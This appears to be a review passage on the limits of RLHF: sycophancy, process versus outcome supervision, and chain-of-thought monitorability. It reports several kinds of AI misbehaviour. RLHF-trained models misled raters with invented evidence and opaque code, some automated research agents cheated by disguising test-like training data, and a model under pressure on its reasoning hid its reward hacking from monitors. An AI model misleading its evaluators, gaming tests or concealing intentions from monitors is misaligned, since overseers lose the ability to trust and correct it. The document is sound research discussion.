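Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't remove the raters' errors, because both models learn from human labels. None of the 14 harm categories covers flattery as such. If raters find a sycophantic answer helpful and see no harm in it, Safe RLHF will reward it just as ordinary RLHF does.

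### Can RLHF teach a model to fool its raters?

Worse, training may make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an ICLR 2025 paper. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

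| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The question-answering model learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote incorrect code that was harder to read but still passed the raters' tests.

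However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model did not see the stories at all, so it had no way to recognise the right answer. The chat model therefore had little chance to learn it.

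Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model. They supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the stories.

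They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two settings. The original researchers replied that they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to read them. On that reading, the experiment shows what RLHF can do when nobody can check the answers, but it is weak evidence about RLHF when the raters and the model have the information they need.

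### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The clearest case of sycophancy in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

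The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment separating the causes, but its account fits the finding by Sharma and colleagues that agreement is one of several things people reward. The user ratings also added a risk that their misconception experiment left out, because ChatGPT users were rating answers to their own questions and about their own beliefs.

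OpenAI's pre-release checks failed for a similar reason. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the favourable numbers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the company's written rules for its models. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

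Sycophancy may do harm beyond giving bad advice. A 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), reported that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI.

### Where in training sycophancy begins

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's sycophancy predated its reinforcement learning, but they could not tell where it came from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, ranging from pretrained models to released assistants. They gave each version multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B".

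The main measurement separates a model's initial confidence in its answer from how much a suggestion shifts that confidence. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, its own answer leads by log(80/10), or about 2.1. A suggestion that reduces this lead by 2.5 changes the answer. For a second model with probabilities of 98% and 1%, the lead is about 4.6, so the same reduction leaves the answer unchanged. The second model looks more independent even though the user influenced it just as much.

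By this measure, deference to a claim in the question begins in pretraining. A professor's claim already swayed the pretrained models more than an unreliable stranger's did. Later training changed the strength of these effects but rarely their order. It also made the models much less likely to change their answers, though they did not discount the user's view.

In conversation, by contrast, pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version gave them up more often. Even on the fifth of questions they had answered most firmly, the released assistants gave up 6–52% of their correct answers. If the user named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, the models with later training switched to it 61–100% of the time.

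Preference training did not always cause this sycophancy. In the Tülu 3 family, the version fine-tuned on sample conversations was the most sycophantic, and later preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, sycophancy increased at every training stage. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger assistants that reason before answering may behave differently. Still, the results show that correcting human ratings alone would not remove all sycophancy.

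### Reducing sycophancy without making models stubborn

Sycophancy can be measured, which makes it a suitable target for automated research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. The agents worked on sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion weights. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip, and the researchers rejected any that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

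For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had produced itself. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so the small model evidently already had some of the necessary ability. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. In two sycophancy runs with the full system, the best methods closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

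Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also occasionally cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, including some in which the agents disguised training data written to resemble the tests.

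A good score on a sycophancy test can mislead, because a model that never changes its mind would pass many of these tests. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy can damage a model's ability to respond to good reasons. Yao and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a model should keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and yield more readily when it was already unsure. Each condition was met by some of the models they tested, but no model met all three.

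## Rewarding each step of reasoning

Human ratings are least reliable when raters can't tell whether an answer is right. A computer can check the answer to most mathematics problems, but a right answer can come from unsound reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* compared two kinds of reward model for judging solutions to such problems. Outcome reward models are trained with feedback on the final answer only (outcome supervision), while process reward models are trained with feedback on each step (process supervision).

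### Labelling 800,000 steps

A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions with one step per line, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful step. The labellers knew the right final answer but weren't shown a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards a particular approach. For the main phase, Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

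Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution, which kept the comparison between process and outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both give the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect one, process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake. About 73% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14% of the solutions reached the right answer. Knowing the location therefore still helps a lot, because an outcome reward model has to infer which part of a mostly correct solution went wrong.

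### Scoring a whole solution

The process reward model gives each step a probability of being right. The score of a solution is the probability that all its steps are right, which the researchers computed as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a solution has five steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90. Its score is the product of these, about 0.25. A solution with five steps at 0.95 scores higher, about 0.77, because one doubtful step lowers the product more than several slightly uncertain ones. The product also penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 score only 0.60. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this penalty and worked almost as well.

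The researchers tested the reward models with best-of-N on 500 held-out problems from MATH, a public set of competition problems. They also used about 230 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the model's pretraining data. The baseline was majority voting, which picks the most common final answer.

| Method of choosing a solution | MATH problems solved, from 1,860 solutions each | Exam questions solved, from 100 solutions each |
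|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On the exams, the outcome reward model beat majority voting overall only because of the mathematics contest questions. It did worse than voting in calculus, chemistry and physics, while the process reward model did better in all three.

The gap between the process and outcome reward models on MATH widened as the number of solutions to choose from grew. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, while the process reward model did not.

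### A fairer comparison

The two large reward models were trained on very different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large and consisted of randomly sampled solutions. The process model's training set, PRM800K, consisted mostly of wrong solutions that the researchers had picked because they looked convincing. Some of the outcome model's labels were also misleading, because automatic answer checking marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

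To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with models pretrained with about 200 times less computing power. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained three kinds of small reward model on the same solutions. One learned from the large model's step labels, another from its verdict on the whole solution, and the third from automatic checks of the final answer.

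Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and the large model's labels for whole solutions beat automatic answer checks. The small models learned the large model's errors, but the final test used the true answers, so a small model could not succeed merely by copying those errors. This experiment is better evidence for process supervision than the headline figures.

The same set-up allowed the researchers to measure how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the wrong ones it rated highest, and the rest were the highest-rated of those that remained. A convincing wrong solution is informative because the reward model must have misjudged at least one of its steps. The researchers estimated that this selection made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. They had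 used a similar strategy when people did the labelling, but could not afford to repeat that work without the strategy, so the estimate is based entirely on labels made by a model.

### Why an earlier study found no difference

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found little difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of feedback. They used reward models to help choose among 96 solutions to each of GSM8K's school math problems. The final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with an outcome reward model and 14.1% with a process reward model.

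Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to scale, because the earlier process reward model was trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions. In their controlled experiment, a little process supervision also did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, but process supervision did better as the number of labels grew.

Process supervision probably also had less to add because the problems were easier. The outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time, so it had apparently already learned to check steps without step labels.

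The type of feedback did affect how sound the reasoning was. Among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% contained a mistake when the model had learned only from final answers, compared with 11.4% when it had learned from solutions written by people. In one example, a model reached the correct number of face masks after reasoning that "there are 2 days in a day".

### Is the safer method also the better one?

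Safety methods sometimes make a model perform worse, an effect known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They consider it safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model trained on outcomes might learn to exploit flaws in how developers measure those outcomes.

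The experiments in "Let's Verify Step by Step" support the claim that process supervision improves performance, but only for reward models and only in mathematics. They did not use the reward model to train the model that writes the solutions, so they could not show that process supervision makes its reasoning more honest. Such training would also test the reward model harder than best-of-N does, because the solution-writing model could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In one published example, the process reward model accepted a solution that counted only half of the possible cases.

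Uesato and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions. After training with a process reward model, 3.8% of its correctly answered solutions contained a mistake, compared with 3.4% with an outcome reward model. The difference is well within the noise, so step labels gave no visible safety benefit here. But mathematics may be a poor place to look for one, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other work, bad behavior can increase reward, for instance when manipulating users raises their satisfaction ratings. Process supervision could help more there, though results from mathematics can't establish that.

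### Automating the labels

Paying people to label each reasoning step is expensive, so researchers looked for substitutes. In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) had a second model complete the solution from each step eight times, and counted the step as good if any attempt reached the right answer. With four attempts per step instead of eight, the labels were 86% accurate in a check of 160 steps.

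Shao and colleagues also used these labels to train a model that writes solutions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH with step rewards, and to 31.3% with rewards from an outcome reward model. Rewarding steps therefore still had a small advantage in training.

Automated labels weaken the safety argument, however. They record whether a step can lead to the right answer, and no person has endorsed the step itself. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, an ICLR 2025 paper, moved further in this direction. They rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance of success:

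progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Suppose one step lowers the chance of reaching a correct answer from 60% to 55%, and a step in another solution raises it from 20% to 40%. A method that scores steps only by the chance afterward ranks the first step higher, even though that step made a correct answer less likely. Scoring steps by the change in that chance gives them −5 and +20 points, so the second ranks higher.

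A separate model, called the prover, estimates these chances by trying to finish the solution. A prover that nearly always succeeds, or nearly always fails, can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, so its ability has to suit the model being trained. According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier automated step rewards had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%. Their method improved accuracy by more than 6% in reinforcement learning and needed five to six times fewer samples.

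They also reject the idea that step rewards should mainly measure correctness, because a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. They may well be right about performance, but rewarding such steps gives up the human-endorsed reasoning that made process supervision attractive for safety.

### The turn to checkable answers

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, have largely turned to rewarding final answers. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), they commonly fine-tune a model on long written reasoning and then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a prominent example. DeepSeek researchers also worked on *Math-Shepherd*, so the company was familiar with rewarding each step.

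One argument for this approach is that a model can game any learned reward model, including one that scores steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this point and adds that the judgements of a process reward model are opaque. A program that compares an answer with the known solution leaves much less to exploit. Process reward models also typically fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, according to a finding by Zheng and colleagues cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). But many real tasks have no answer that a program can check, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others unevenly.

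### Does pressure on reasoning make it less honest?

Rewarding only the answer can be useful for safety because it puts no direct pressure on the written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading laboratories, recommends reading models' chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave, but warns that this safeguard may be fragile. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention might keep the intention but stop writing it down.

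Google saw something like this in a training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, according to a passage from its Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's rate of mentioning hacking stayed about the same, so the pressure is the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small experiment.

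Process supervision need not have this effect, because it rewards steps for being correct, and an honest admission does not make a step mathematically wrong. The effect depends on what the reward favours. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The method substantially restored monitorability, the ease with which a monitor can detect misbehaviour, in models that had lost it. It uses no feedback from a monitor, so training does not teach the model to evade a particular monitor.

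Written reasoning has nevertheless become less dependable. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale it examined. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models still struggled to control what their chains of thought revealed. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* had found that better pretraining helps models reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the company expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

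The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion from its tests of unreleased models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

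These changes affect process supervision as well as monitoring, because a reward model can grade only the steps the language model writes down. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written steps may not represent a model's internal reasoning.
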